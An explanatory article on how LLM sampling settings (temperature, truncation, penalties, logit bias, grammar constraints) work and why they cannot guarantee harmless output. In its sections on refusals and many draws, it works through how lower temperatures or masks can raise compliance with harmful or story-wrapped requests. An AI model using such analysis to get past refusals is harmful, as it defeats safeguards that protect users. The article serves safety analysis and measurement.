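# Can decoding settings keep generated text coherent, on topic and harmless?

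## How a model's probabilities become text, and what the settings change

A large language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Decoding turns those probabilities into writing. It picks one piece, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until it meets a stopping condition. Developers can adjust decoding through a few numbers called sampling settings, the best known of which are temperature and top-p. These settings change only how the next piece is picked, not the model itself.

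OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the current reference page for one of its programming interfaces, describes a temperature of 0.8 as making output "more random" and one of 0.2 as making it "more focused and deterministic". A developer may take "focused" to mean "reliable", or even "safe", and turn the temperature down to make a chatbot behave better. Whether this works depends on which kind of bad behaviour the developer wants to prevent.

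### Three ways for an answer to fail

Take the request "Write a one-line reply to my neighbour, who complained about my dog barking", and three bad answers to it:

- "I am sorry the the bark of Thursday neighbour quietly lamp."
- "I am sorry to hear your flight was late; the airline may owe you compensation."
- "I am sick of your complaints, and if you knock on my door again you will regret it."

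The sentence with the lamp in it is incoherent because it does not make sense as English. Text that contradicts itself or repeats one phrase endlessly is also incoherent. The advice about the airline is coherent but not relevant. Relevant text answers the request and stays within any subject set for the conversation. The threat is a one-line reply to the neighbour in good English, but it is harmful. Researchers count output as harmful when a human or automatic judge rates it as toxic (insults, threats, slurs) or finds that it gives real help with a harmful request.

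Text can easily have one of these properties without the others. The lamp sentence, for example, is harmless but useless. When a request is for something dangerous, such as a recipe for a poison, relevance and harmlessness conflict, because the more exactly an answer fits the request, the more harmful it is.

How likely a model is to produce the threat depends first on its training. A base model is trained only to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives the aim of this training as minimising −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), where the sum runs over every piece of the training text. The model therefore learns to give high probability to whatever people actually wrote next. The 140 gigabytes of text used in *CTRL* included Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg books, Amazon reviews and posts from 45 Reddit forums. People also write threats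 to their neighbours, so a model that predicts human writing accurately will give such threats some probability.

Safety training is further training that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, so that harmful continuations become less probable. Its most visible result is the refusal, where the model declines a request. A filter is a classifier or rule, separate from the model, that checks the request or the output and can block it. OpenAI's interface handles both separately from the sampling settings. Each response has a field for a refusal, and a separate option runs moderation on the input and output.

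Unlike safety training, changing a sampling setting takes a moment and needs no data. It is therefore useful to know how far the settings alone can keep generated text coherent, relevant and harmless, and why safety usually needs training or filters as well.

### From the prompt to the next token

A model handles text in pieces called tokens. OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage* estimates that a token of English is roughly four characters, or three quarters of a word, and shows "ChatGPT is great!" split into six tokens: "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!". A space belongs to the token that follows it, so "great" with a space in front and "great" without one are different tokens. A model's vocabulary, its full set of tokens, is large. Keskar and colleagues used about 250,000 tokens, which they say is about four times as many as similar models use.

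Suppose the model has the request about the dog as its prompt, and decoding has so far produced "I am". The model runs over all of that text and puts out a logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. With zᵢ for the logit of token i,

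pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

As an example, a vocabulary of only five tokens could have the invented logits 2.30 for "sorry", 1.61 for "so", 0.88 for "afraid", 0.47 for "glad" and 0 for "sick". Their exponentials are about 10, 5, 2.4, 1.6 and 1, which add up to 20. Dividing each by 20 gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05. Adding the same amount to all five logits would multiply every exponential by the same factor and leave the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

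The computer then generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "sorry" if the number falls below 0.50, "so" if it falls between 0.50 and 0.75, and so on up the scale. The chosen token joins the text, and the model computes new logits for "I am sorry" or "I am so". Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of the token probabilities at each step, P(x₁ … xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). Ordinary sampling never revises a token, so the model has to continue from an unlucky draw.

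None of the five tokens is harmful by itself. A reply that starts with "I am sick" can be kind, as in "I am sick with worry that he kept you up", and one that starts with "I am sorry" can be an insult, as in "I am sorry you are such a miserable old fool".

### Temperature, greedy decoding and beam search

Temperature, or T, divides every logit before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the division doubles the logits, which squares their exponentials, so 10, 5, 2.4, 1.6 and 1 become 100, 25, 5.76, 2.56 and 1, and the probabilities become about 0.74, 0.19, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. At T = 2 the exponentials are replaced by their square roots, and the probabilities become more even, at about 0.34, 0.24, 0.17, 0.14 and 0.11. "Sorry" is ten times as likely as "sick" at T = 1, a hundred times as likely at T = 0.5, and only about three times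 as likely at T = 2. The name "temperature" comes from statistical physics, where the same formula describes how a system spreads over its possible states, and a hotter system spreads more evenly.

The top token's probability approaches 1 as T approaches zero, and all five tokens' probabilities approach 0.20 as T grows without limit. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software instead chooses the token with the largest logit every time, which is called greedy decoding. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, treats any temperature below 0.00001 as zero.

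Keskar and colleagues give an example that favors greedy decoding. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", a well-trained model puts the most probability on Canberra but some on Melbourne, Sydney, Brisbane, Darwin and Perth. Sampling will occasionally pick one of the wrong cities, even though the model ranked the right one first. But greedy decoding tends to fall into loops. Cohere's *Advanced Generation Parameters*, a guide from a company that sells language models, compares it to repeatedly tapping the top suggestion on a phone keyboard. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* advises customers whose output never ends to raise the temperature to at least 0.1. It also warns that responses at a temperature of zero are "mostly deterministic", with a little variation still possible.

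Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most probable text. Suppose that after "I am", the token "sorry" has a probability of 0.50 and "so" has 0.25. After "sorry", the most probable token is "about", at 0.30, while after "so" it is "sorry", at 0.90. Greedy decoding picks "sorry" first and produces "I am sorry about", which has a probability of 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15, even though "I am so sorry" is more probable, at 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225.

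Beam search is a way of catching such cases. It keeps a fixed number B of partial texts, extends each of them by every possible token, scores each extension by the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities, and keeps the B extensions with the highest scores:

score(y₁ … yₜ) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | prompt, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

With B = 2, the search keeps "sorry" and "so" after the first step and ranks "so sorry" first after the second. With B = 1, beam search is the same as greedy decoding. Holtzman and colleagues note that finding the single most probable text is intractable, which is why people use a few beams. They also note that beam search suits tasks such as translation, where the input largely determines the output. vLLM offers beam search as an extra option, which OpenAI's interface does not support, according to vLLM's documentation.

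### Truncation: top-k, top-p and min-p

A real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that would be absurd in any given place, and softmax gives every one of them a sliver of probability. Holtzman and colleagues call these the "unreliable tail" and blame it for the incoherence of plain sampling: each token in it is improbable, but the tail as a whole gets more probability than it should. Truncation cuts the tail off. Every method of truncation selects a set V of tokens to keep, gives all others a probability of zero, and rescales what is left so that it adds up to 1:

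p′ᵢ = pᵢ / Σⱼ∈V pⱼ for every token i in V

The methods differ only in how they select V.

Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, only "sorry" and "so" remain, with rescaled probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. With k = 1, top-k is the same as greedy decoding. Holtzman and colleagues object to a fixed k because distributions vary greatly in shape. Hundreds of nouns may be reasonable after "She bought a", so a small k makes the text bland. Where only one or two tokens make sense, a large k keeps unsuitable tokens, and rescaling makes them more likely than before.

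Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p, or nucleus, sampling, which lets the size of V vary. It keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.8, the running total goes 0.50, 0.75, 0.87. It passes 0.8 at "afraid", so three tokens are kept and their probabilities are rescaled to 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. At p = 0.1, the value OpenAI uses as its example, only "sorry" would remain, because its probability of 0.50 is already above the threshold. In Cohere's guide, the sum of the shortlist "does not exceed" the threshold, which, read literally, would leave two tokens at p = 0.8.

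Min-p multiplies the probability of the most likely token by a base value, then keeps every token whose probability is at least that product (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, *Turning Up the Heat*, 2024).

V = { i : pᵢ ≥ p_base × p_max }

With a base value of 0.2, the threshold is 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10, and the same three tokens remain as under top-p = 0.8. In practice people set the base value lower. Nguyen and colleagues recommend 0.05 to 0.1. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the manual for a popular code library, gives 0.01 to 0.2 as the typical range and describes it as about as selective as top-p values from 0.99 to 0.8.

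Top-p and min-p give different results when the temperature changes. Nguyen and colleagues show this with a sentence about rainbows that stops after "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". At T = 1 the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3 percent. At T = 3 that falls to 34.4 percent, and top-p still keeps "water", "moisture" and even "a". Min-p keeps only "light", at 80.9 percent, and "sunlight", at 19.1 percent.

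Min-p does not always have this advantage, though. It is applied after temperature has flattened the probabilities, so it keeps a token if the token's original probability was at least p_base^T times that of the top token. In the five-token example, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the threshold for min-p = 0.2 from a fifth of the top probability to a twenty-fifth. All five tokens then pass, including "sick", while top-p = 0.8 keeps four. The example lacks the long tail of bad tokens that inflates the set under top-p.

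### Penalties and biases for particular tokens

Temperature and truncation apply the same rule to every token, while other settings single out certain tokens, mostly to stop a text from repeating itself.

The repetition penalty comes from Keskar and colleagues, who wanted the accuracy of greedy decoding without its loops. For every token that has already appeared, it divides the logit by a number θ:

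zᵢ becomes zᵢ/θ if token i has appeared before

"CTRL: A Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation" reports that a repetition penalty θ of about 1.2 worked well. If "sorry" has already appeared in the reply, dividing its logit by 1.2 lowers it from 2.30 to 1.92. Its probability falls from 0.50 to 0.41, and the other four candidate tokens share the difference. Hugging Face's version applies the penalty once per token, however often the token has occurred.

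Division is an odd choice here because it doesn't always make repetition less likely. A logit of zero stays zero, so if "sick" were the repeated token, the penalty would not change its logit. A negative logit moves up towards zero, which makes the repetition more likely. Programmers have patched this. The documentation of the code library *llm chain llama sys* lists the penalty "with negative logit fix".

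OpenAI's frequency and presence penalties subtract, and so avoid the problem. If token i has occurred cᵢ times,

zᵢ becomes zᵢ − cᵢ × α_frequency − [1 if cᵢ > 0, otherwise 0] × α_presence

The frequency penalty grows with each occurrence of a token, while the presence penalty applies only once. Suppose "sorry" has occurred three times and both coefficients are 0.5. The penalties lower its logit by 3 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, and its probability falls from 0.50 to 0.12, below those of "so", "afraid" and "glad". OpenAI allows values from −2 to 2, suggests 0.1 to 1 for a modest effect, and warns that 2 can noticeably degrade the text.

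Software differs in which text it checks for earlier occurrences. In vLLM, the frequency and presence penalties are based only on the generated text, while the repetition penalty also includes the prompt. Cohere includes the prompt in its frequency penalty. Including the prompt can affect relevance, because it makes "dog", "neighbour" and "barking" less likely in a reply that should be about the neighbour and the barking dog. OpenAI says a positive presence penalty makes the model more likely "to talk about new topics".

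*LZ Penalty* (2025), which proposes a new penalty, says the industry's standard sampler combines temperature, top-k, top-p and a frequency or repetition penalty. It also says better training has made such penalties largely unnecessary in recent frontier chat models, even under greedy decoding.

Logit bias adds a number of the developer's choice to the logit of a chosen token:

zᵢ becomes zᵢ + bᵢ

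OpenAI accepts bias values from −100 to 100. A bias of 1 on "afraid" multiplies its exponential by 2.718 and raises its probability from 0.12 to 0.27. A bias of −100 on "sorry" effectively removes it, and the probabilities of the other four tokens rise to 0.50, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.10. Banning a token may not ban the word, since OpenAI notes in its help pages that a model may still write it in capitals or spell it out from smaller tokens. Many words take several tokens, and for those vLLM has a separate list of banned words. It blocks only the last token of a listed word, and only when that token would complete the word.

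Here is the five-token example under each setting, with the others switched off.

| Setting | sorry | so | afraid | glad | sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (T = 1) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| T = 2 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Top-k = 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p = 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p = 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
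| Repetition penalty 1.2, "sorry" already used | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Frequency and presence penalties 0.5, "sorry" used three times | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Logit bias −100 on "sorry" | ≈0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

### Stopping, and getting the same text twice

Generation normally ends when decoding picks a special token that marks the end of the text. Developers can also set a stop sequence, a string that halts generation as soon as it appears. OpenAI accepts up to four stop sequences and leaves them out of the text it returns. Google Cloud's stop sequences are case-sensitive. For the reply to the neighbour, a line break would be a sensible stop sequence, since the request was for one line.

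A length limit stops generation after a set number of tokens, even if the text is unfinished. In a Hugging Face example using GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, a message about an e-book reaches its 30-token limit and ends "published in 2010. Although". On OpenAI's interface, the limit also covers reasoning tokens, the working that some models produce before their visible answer. Length limits and stop sequences change only how much of the text the reader gets, not the model's probabilities.

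The seed is the starting value for the random number generator used in the draws. The same seed should give the same random numbers, and so the same text if the model, prompt and settings are also the same. If a seed produces 0.62 at the crucial step, the reply will begin "I am so" every time. However, Google Cloud and OpenAI both describe repeatability only as a best effort, and OpenAI now marks the seed as deprecated. Providers have also withdrawn some other settings from newer models.

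### The order of operations

Several settings can be active at once, and the result then depends on their order. In vLLM, a single step after the model has produced its logits goes as follows:

1. Remove any token that is not on the list of allowed tokens, if there is one, and block banned words.
2. Add the logit biases.
3. Apply the repetition, frequency and presence penalties.
4. Under greedy decoding, take the token with the largest logit and finish.
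5. Otherwise divide the logits by the temperature.
6. Apply min-p, then top-k and top-p.
7. Draw a token from what remains.

*Sampling parameters*, the manual of another engine, describes applying the penalties last, after truncation. The order matters if top-k = 2 is added to the case in which "sorry" has occurred three times and both penalties are 0.5. In vLLM, the penalties first push "sorry" down to fourth place, so top-k keeps only "so" and "afraid". With truncation first, top-k keeps "sorry" and "so", and the penalties then leave "sorry" with a probability of 0.21. Identical settings can therefore give different results, which matters to anyone who copies settings from one system to another or compares experiments that ran on different software.

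vLLM's documentation also sorts the operations by whether they can affect greedy decoding. Biases, bans and penalties can, because they are able to move a different token into first place. Temperature and min-p cannot, and neither can top-k or top-p: whatever token the model ranked highest before these operations still ranks highest after them. Across all the settings, the formulas take in a token's score, its rank, its identity and the number of times it has occurred. They contain no term for what the sentence means.

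## What the mathematics of sampling allows and rules out

Because the formulas have no term for meaning, some conclusions about harm follow without any experiment. For temperature and truncation, the argument goes like this:

1. Each setting turns one list of token probabilities into another and takes nothing else as input.
2. Two tokens with the same probability therefore get the same treatment, whatever they mean.
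3. No setting moves a less probable token above a more probable one.
4. So if the model ranks a harmful token above the harmless alternative, no value of temperature, top-k, top-p or min-p will put the harmless one ahead.

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters*, put the claim about inputs in formal terms. They define a sampling adapter as a function from one probability distribution over the vocabulary to another, and they write temperature, top-k and top-p as functions of this kind. Swap the probabilities of "glad" and "sick" in the five-token example, and each function returns the same numbers as before, with those two swapped. (Top-k has to break a tie at its cut-off somehow, but it has no way of breaking it by meaning.)

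Nadeem, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation*, proved that top-k, top-p and temperatures below 1 all preserve the ranking of tokens by probability. The same is true of temperatures above 1, because raising probabilities to any positive power keeps the larger ones larger, and of min-p, because it removes only the least likely tokens. They also proved that the gaps between the log-probabilities of the surviving tokens keep their proportions, so temperature can't widen the gap between "glad" and "sick" without widening every other gap by the same factor.

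Ji, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex*, reach a similar point by another route. They show that greedy decoding, ordinary sampling, top-k and top-p all solve one problem, which is to choose the next-token probabilities q that make this quantity as large as possible:

Σᵥ q(v) × s(v) − λ × Ω(q)

Here s(v) is the model's own score for token v, Ω(q) is a penalty on the shape of the distribution (for example, on being too concentrated), and λ is the weight of that penalty. Truncation also requires that certain tokens get zero probability. Decoding can penalize a token for harm only if it adds another score from an outside source, as guided decoding does.

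Logit biases and bans can change the ranking of tokens, but they also apply regardless of meaning. For example, a bias on "sick" applies equally to a threat and to "sick with worry".

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, tested whether sampling settings can correct a model's preferences, though they did not study harm. They asked models to pick a number from 0 to 9 with equal chances. OLMo3-7B-Think, told to answer directly, put 69 percent of its probability on the digit 3. In runs with other models, they varied temperature from 0 to 2, top-p from 0.1 to 1 and top-k from 10 upwards, one at a time, and the outputs failed statistical tests for the requested distribution every time. Raising the temperature as high as 10 did not fix this either, and the models increasingly failed to put the number in the required format. This follows from the formula, because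 a very high temperature evens out the probabilities over the whole vocabulary, not just the ten digits.

### Why the same settings do help with coherence

Truncation still improves coherence. Meister and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to a token that does occur. The model therefore learns to give every token a little probability everywhere. This helps recall (covering everything people might write) but hurts precision (writing only good text), and truncation gives up some recall to gain precision.

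Truncation makes text more coherent because incoherent tokens are mostly improbable. For example, "lamp" is very improbable after "I am sorry the bark of Thursday neighbour quietly". But a threat in an angry exchange between neighbours may be what people usually write. As Aboulalaâ (2026) puts it in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, "High probability therefore means typical, not correct". It doesn't mean harmless either. The more strongly a fault is associated with low probability, the better truncation works against it.

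### A refusal and an answer with one token each

Suppose a request is harmful and the first token settles the outcome: one token begins a refusal and the other begins an answer that complies. Temperature then has a simple effect on the odds between them:

odds at T = (odds at T = 1)^(1/T)

If a model refuses a request with probability 0.95 at temperature 1, the odds of refusal are 19 to 1. At temperature 0.5, the odds rise to 361 to 1, and compliance falls from 5 percent to about 0.3 percent. At temperature 2, the odds fall to the square root of 19, about 4.4 to 1, and compliance rises to about 19 percent. A developer who tested only this request would lower the temperature.

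A request that the user has wrapped in a story might have a refusal probability of only 0.40, which puts the odds of compliance at 1.5 to 1. At T = 0.5 the odds rise to 2.25 to 1, and the model complies 69 percent of the time instead of 60. At T = 2 compliance drops to 55 percent. The developer's lower temperature has therefore made this request more dangerous, and a higher one would have made it slightly less so. But no temperature brings compliance below 50 percent, and temperatures high enough to bring it close to 50 also flatten the probabilities of every later word.

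| Setting | Compliance if refusal has 0.95 | Compliance if refusal has 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 19% | 55% |
| T = 1 | 5% | 60% |
| T = 0.5 | 0.3% | 69% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% |
| Top-p = 0.9, T = 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Top-p = 0.5, T = 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Min-p = 0.1, T = 1 | 0% | 60% |

Truncation can remove the harmful token altogether, which no temperature above zero can do. At top-p = 0.5, however, it also removes the refusal for the second request.

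Combining temperature with truncation can make the probability of compliance jump. In software that applies temperature first, top-p = 0.9 keeps compliance with the first request at zero as long as refusal has at least 0.9 of the probability, which is true up to about T = 1.34. Just above that, the compliant token returns to the set with a probability of 10 percent. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) notes that the top-k set is the same at every temperature. Applying temperature after truncation also keeps the top-p and min-p sets from growing as temperature rises.

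An average over many requests can hide these opposite effects. In an invented set of 100 harmful requests, 90 are like the first and 10 are like the second. At T = 1 the model complies with 10.5 of them on average. At T = 0.5 it complies with about 7.2, nearly all of them among the ten requests that were already the most dangerous at T = 1. Greedy decoding complies with exactly those ten, which is worse than T = 0.5 and barely better than T = 1.

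### More than two possible openings

Real models can refuse or comply in many different words, and this complicates the rule. Lowering the temperature slightly raises a token's probability if its logit is above the average logit, weighted by probability, and lowers it otherwise:

change in pᵢ per unit of 1/T = pᵢ × (zᵢ − z̄), where z̄ = Σⱼ pⱼzⱼ

The word "so" in the five-token example shows both effects. Its probability rises from 0.24 to 0.25 as T falls from 2 to 1, then drops to 0.19 at T = 0.5.

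The effect of temperature on a group of tokens, such as all those that open a compliant answer, depends on how the probability is spread within the group. Suppose refusals always begin with the same token, at 0.40, while compliance has six possible openings at 0.10 each. The total for compliance is 60 percent, as in the second request above. At T = 0.5, the squared probabilities are 0.16 for refusal and six times 0.01 for compliance, so compliance falls to 27 percent. Under greedy decoding it falls to zero, because the refusal token is the most likely single token.

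Lowering the temperature can also have the reverse effect, making a model that usually refuses comply more often. If a model has one compliant opening, "Sure", with probability 0.30 and seven refusing openings with probability 0.10 each, it refuses 70 percent of the time at T = 1. At T = 0.5 it complies 56 percent of the time, and under greedy decoding it always complies. This happens because refusal's probability is split among seven openings, as similar candidates split the vote in an election. A refusal rate measured at T = 1 is therefore not enough to predict whether refusals will become more or less common at a lower temperature.

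### Choosing tokens and choosing texts

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text by a much wider margin than it did with the reply "I am so sorry". Suppose token A has a probability of 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely endings, while token B has a probability of 0.4 and leads to only one. Each text that starts with A then has a probability of 0.06, and the text that starts with B has 0.4. Greedy decoding picks A, so it produces a text less than a sixth as probable as the one that starts with B.

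Low temperatures have the same fault. Setting T = 0.5 squares the first-step probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B and rescales them, which lowers B's share from 40 to 31 percent. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts instead raises B's share to 82 percent, because the one text with B gets 0.16 and each of the ten texts with A gets only 0.0036.

Karan and Du (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Sampling* that temperature and whole-text sharpening are different in general, and called the belief that they are the same "a common misconception". To weight each possible next token, whole-text sharpening raises the probability of every text that could follow to a power, then adds the results. Temperature adds the probabilities first and raises the sum to the power, so it can't distinguish a sum that came from one likely text from the same sum that came from many unlikely ones. *Sharpen Without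 Search* (2026) gives a similar two-token example, in which answers that begin with an uncertain token have a probability of 0.308 under temperature 1/2 and 0.213 under whole-text sharpening.

The same loss of information matters for harm. When decoding chooses between A and B, the only information available about A's ten endings is the number 0.6. That number would be the same whether all ten were kind replies to the neighbour or nine were threats. A person reading the finished reply can tell the difference, but the choice between A and B has already been made by then.

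Choosing among whole texts would remove the short-sightedness of token-by-token sampling, but it would not by itself make output safe, because the ranking would still be by probability and a harmful text can be the most probable one. The gains that Karan and Du report are in reasoning. Their method repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and accepts or rejects each change according to its probability. On mathematics problems, it brought base models, without further training, close to the results of reinforcement learning.

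The most probable text is also not always a good one. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) describes a 2019 translation experiment in which an exact search for the most probable output often returned an empty text, which is harmless but useless. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024), Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues built versions of top-k and top-p that rescale probabilities over whole texts instead of at each token, and found that they did worse than the ordinary versions in most configurations. The distortion from rescaling at each token seems to be part of what makes truncation useful. Whole-text sampling also takes a lot of computation. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that the practical approximations fail to reproduce the intended distribution with realistic amounts of computation.

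### Small probabilities and many draws

A temperature above zero makes an improbable harmful answer rarer without ever making it impossible, so the number of answers matters. If each answer is harmful with probability p, it is harmless with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, n answers are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harmful answer is therefore

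1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this probability is 63 percent. It is about 10 percent for 100 draws and 95 percent for 3,000. The formula applies equally to one user who keeps pressing "regenerate" and to a thousand users who each send the same request once.

Lowering the temperature can greatly reduce the risk. If one token decides between refusal and compliance, and compliance has a probability of 0.001 at T = 1, then T = 0.5 reduces it to about one in a million. The chance of at least one compliant response is then 0.1 percent in a thousand draws and returns to 63 percent only after a million. That may be enough for a small service, but deployed models handle billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

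Truncation can set p to exactly zero, making n irrelevant, but only for texts that contain at least one token below the cut-off. A threat can consist entirely of words that are ordinary in context, as in "if you knock on my door again you will regret it", and truncation does not prevent such a text.

Requests also differ in how likely they are to produce a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this likelihood the elicitation probability, and for n different requests answered once each they replace the power with a product:

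1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

For a given average failure rate, the risk of at least one failure is lowest when every request is equally likely to fail. A hundred requests that each fail with probability 0.01 give a risk of 63 percent. If 99 of them never fail and one always does, the average is the same but the risk is 100 percent. The average failure rate therefore understates the risk when a few requests are much more likely to fail than the rest.

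Jones and colleagues found that they could extrapolate the highest elicitation probabilities in a large set of requests from a small set. They tested Claude models from 2024 with requests for instructions on dangerous substances, using 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000. Of those forecasts, 86 percent fell within a factor of ten of the true value. A developer can use the formula to combine the probabilities, but has to get them from tests like these.

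### Checking greedy output in advance

Greedy decoding seems to avoid the problem of many draws, because it should give the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. Then p is either 0 or 1, and reading the answer once shows which. A company whose chatbot offers 200 buttons, each sending a fixed prompt, could generate all 200 answers, have someone read them and correct the bad ones.

This works, and temperature zero helps by making the answers repeatable, but the person who reads them judges whether they are harmful. Once that person has approved the 200 answers, the company may as well store them and use those instead of running the model.

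Storing them is also safer, because identical settings don't guarantee identical text on a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026) explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the result. Servers process requests in batches for speed, and the batch size can change that order. If two tokens have nearly equal logits, the difference can change which one ranks first, and every later token then depends on the changed text.

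Nobody can read every answer a chatbot could give if it accepts free text, because, as Aboulalaâ points out, the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to check, and a user looking for a harmful answer can pick any of them. Testing a sample of prompts gives an estimate of the failure rate but no guarantee about the next prompt.

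### Fixed answer lists and grammars

Developers can get a guarantee from decoding by restricting the possible outputs. The simplest restriction is a fixed list of answers, such as "yes", "no" and "ask a pharmacist". At each step the software gives zero probability to every token that doesn't continue one of the listed answers, then rescales the probabilities of the rest. After "ask a", for example, it allows only tokens that continue towards "pharmacist". Because the list contains no threats, the model can't produce one at any temperature.

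A grammar extends the idea to answers that nobody could list one by one. It is a set of rules that says which strings are valid, such as the rules for a computer program or a form with named fields. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the procedure:

1. A parser, a program that checks text against the grammar, reads the text so far and returns the tokens that may come next.
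2. The decoder sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest.
3. Greedy decoding, beam search or sampling picks one of the remaining tokens as usual.
4. The parser reads the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the text is complete.

The parser rejects a token if no valid text could follow it, so a finished output always obeys the grammar. A length limit can cut the output off before it finishes. Changing the temperature cannot let a rejected token through, since a probability of zero stays zero at any temperature above zero.

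Masking is an exception to the argument about probabilities, because the mask depends on which token it is and where it stands. But it enforces only what the person who wrote the list or grammar could specify in advance, and the form of an answer is much easier to specify than its effect. For example, "yes" is a harmless word, but it may be a dangerous reply to "Can I take four more of these tablets?"

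Free text inside a form has no such protection. Suppose the reply to the neighbour has two fields, "tone", which must be "friendly" or "firm", and "message", which can contain any text. The grammar guarantees both fields and a permitted tone, but it also accepts "friendly" followed by the threat about knocking on the door. A stricter grammar could limit the message's length or characters, but no practical grammar can separate threatening English sentences from all others.

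A mask can make harm more likely. In the earlier example, the model refuses a request with a probability of 0.95. If the form has no place for a refusal, the mask removes the refusal and rescales the remaining 0.05 to 1, so the model complies every time. A developer who wants the model to be able to refuse has to include a refusal among the valid outputs.

### How a grammar distorts the probabilities

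Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a subtler problem in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model, for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and about 90 percent of its answers did end in 1. They then applied a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit binary strings starting with 1. Under this grammar, only 30 percent of the answers ended in 1.

This again happens because decoding chooses one token at a time. The model gives 0 and 1 about equal probability as the first digit. The parser allows both, since each can lead to a valid string, so decoding picks 0 about half the time. After that, the only valid string is 00000, which has the right form but is the wrong answer. The model had given that complete string a probability of about two in ten billion.

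*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses the same grammar with a model that gives every token equal probability. Of the 17 valid strings, 16 start with 1 and the other is 00000, so each should have a probability of 1/17. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

Park and colleagues also work out what correct decoding would require. It would weight each next token by how likely the model is to reach a valid text after it:

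weight of token = P(token | text so far) × c(text so far + token)

The number c is the probability that the model, continuing without restrictions, would produce a valid text. Ordinary grammar-constrained decoding replaces c with 1 whenever c is above zero, even after a first digit of 0, when c is almost zero.

With "harmless" in place of "valid", the formula gives what safe decoding would need, which is the probability, for each candidate token, that the text will turn out harmless if that token is picked. Temperature and truncation do not estimate this probability. To calculate it exactly, a developer would need a way to judge whether a finished text is harmless and would have to sum over every possible continuation.

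The sum is impractical to compute even for grammars, where the judge is a simple program. Park and colleagues proposed an algorithm that learns c from its own earlier samples and converges to the right distribution, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that in their experiments it could take thousands of samples to start converging. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that the algorithm must encounter each forbidden output before it can exclude it, and that the number of forbidden outputs grows exponentially with length. *GrammarRL* (2026) still describes the exact calculation as generally impractical and instead trains the model under the grammar.

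A simpler exact method is to let the model write freely, check the finished text and start again if the text fails. This does not change the relative probabilities of the valid texts, but it is slow when most texts fail. The method is in effect a filter with retries, so its reliability depends on the accuracy of the check.

### What is left to measurement

The proofs about ranking hold for every model. They rule out a universal safe setting because every setting fails if there is even one prompt on which the harmful token ranks first. They don't show how many such prompts a given model has. Safety training could make them very rare, and then a low temperature would be a sensible extra precaution. The proofs also assume the probabilities are known, but a tester sees only the answers and has to estimate the probabilities from repeated draws. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that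 a single draw misclassifies 7.6 percent of prompts.

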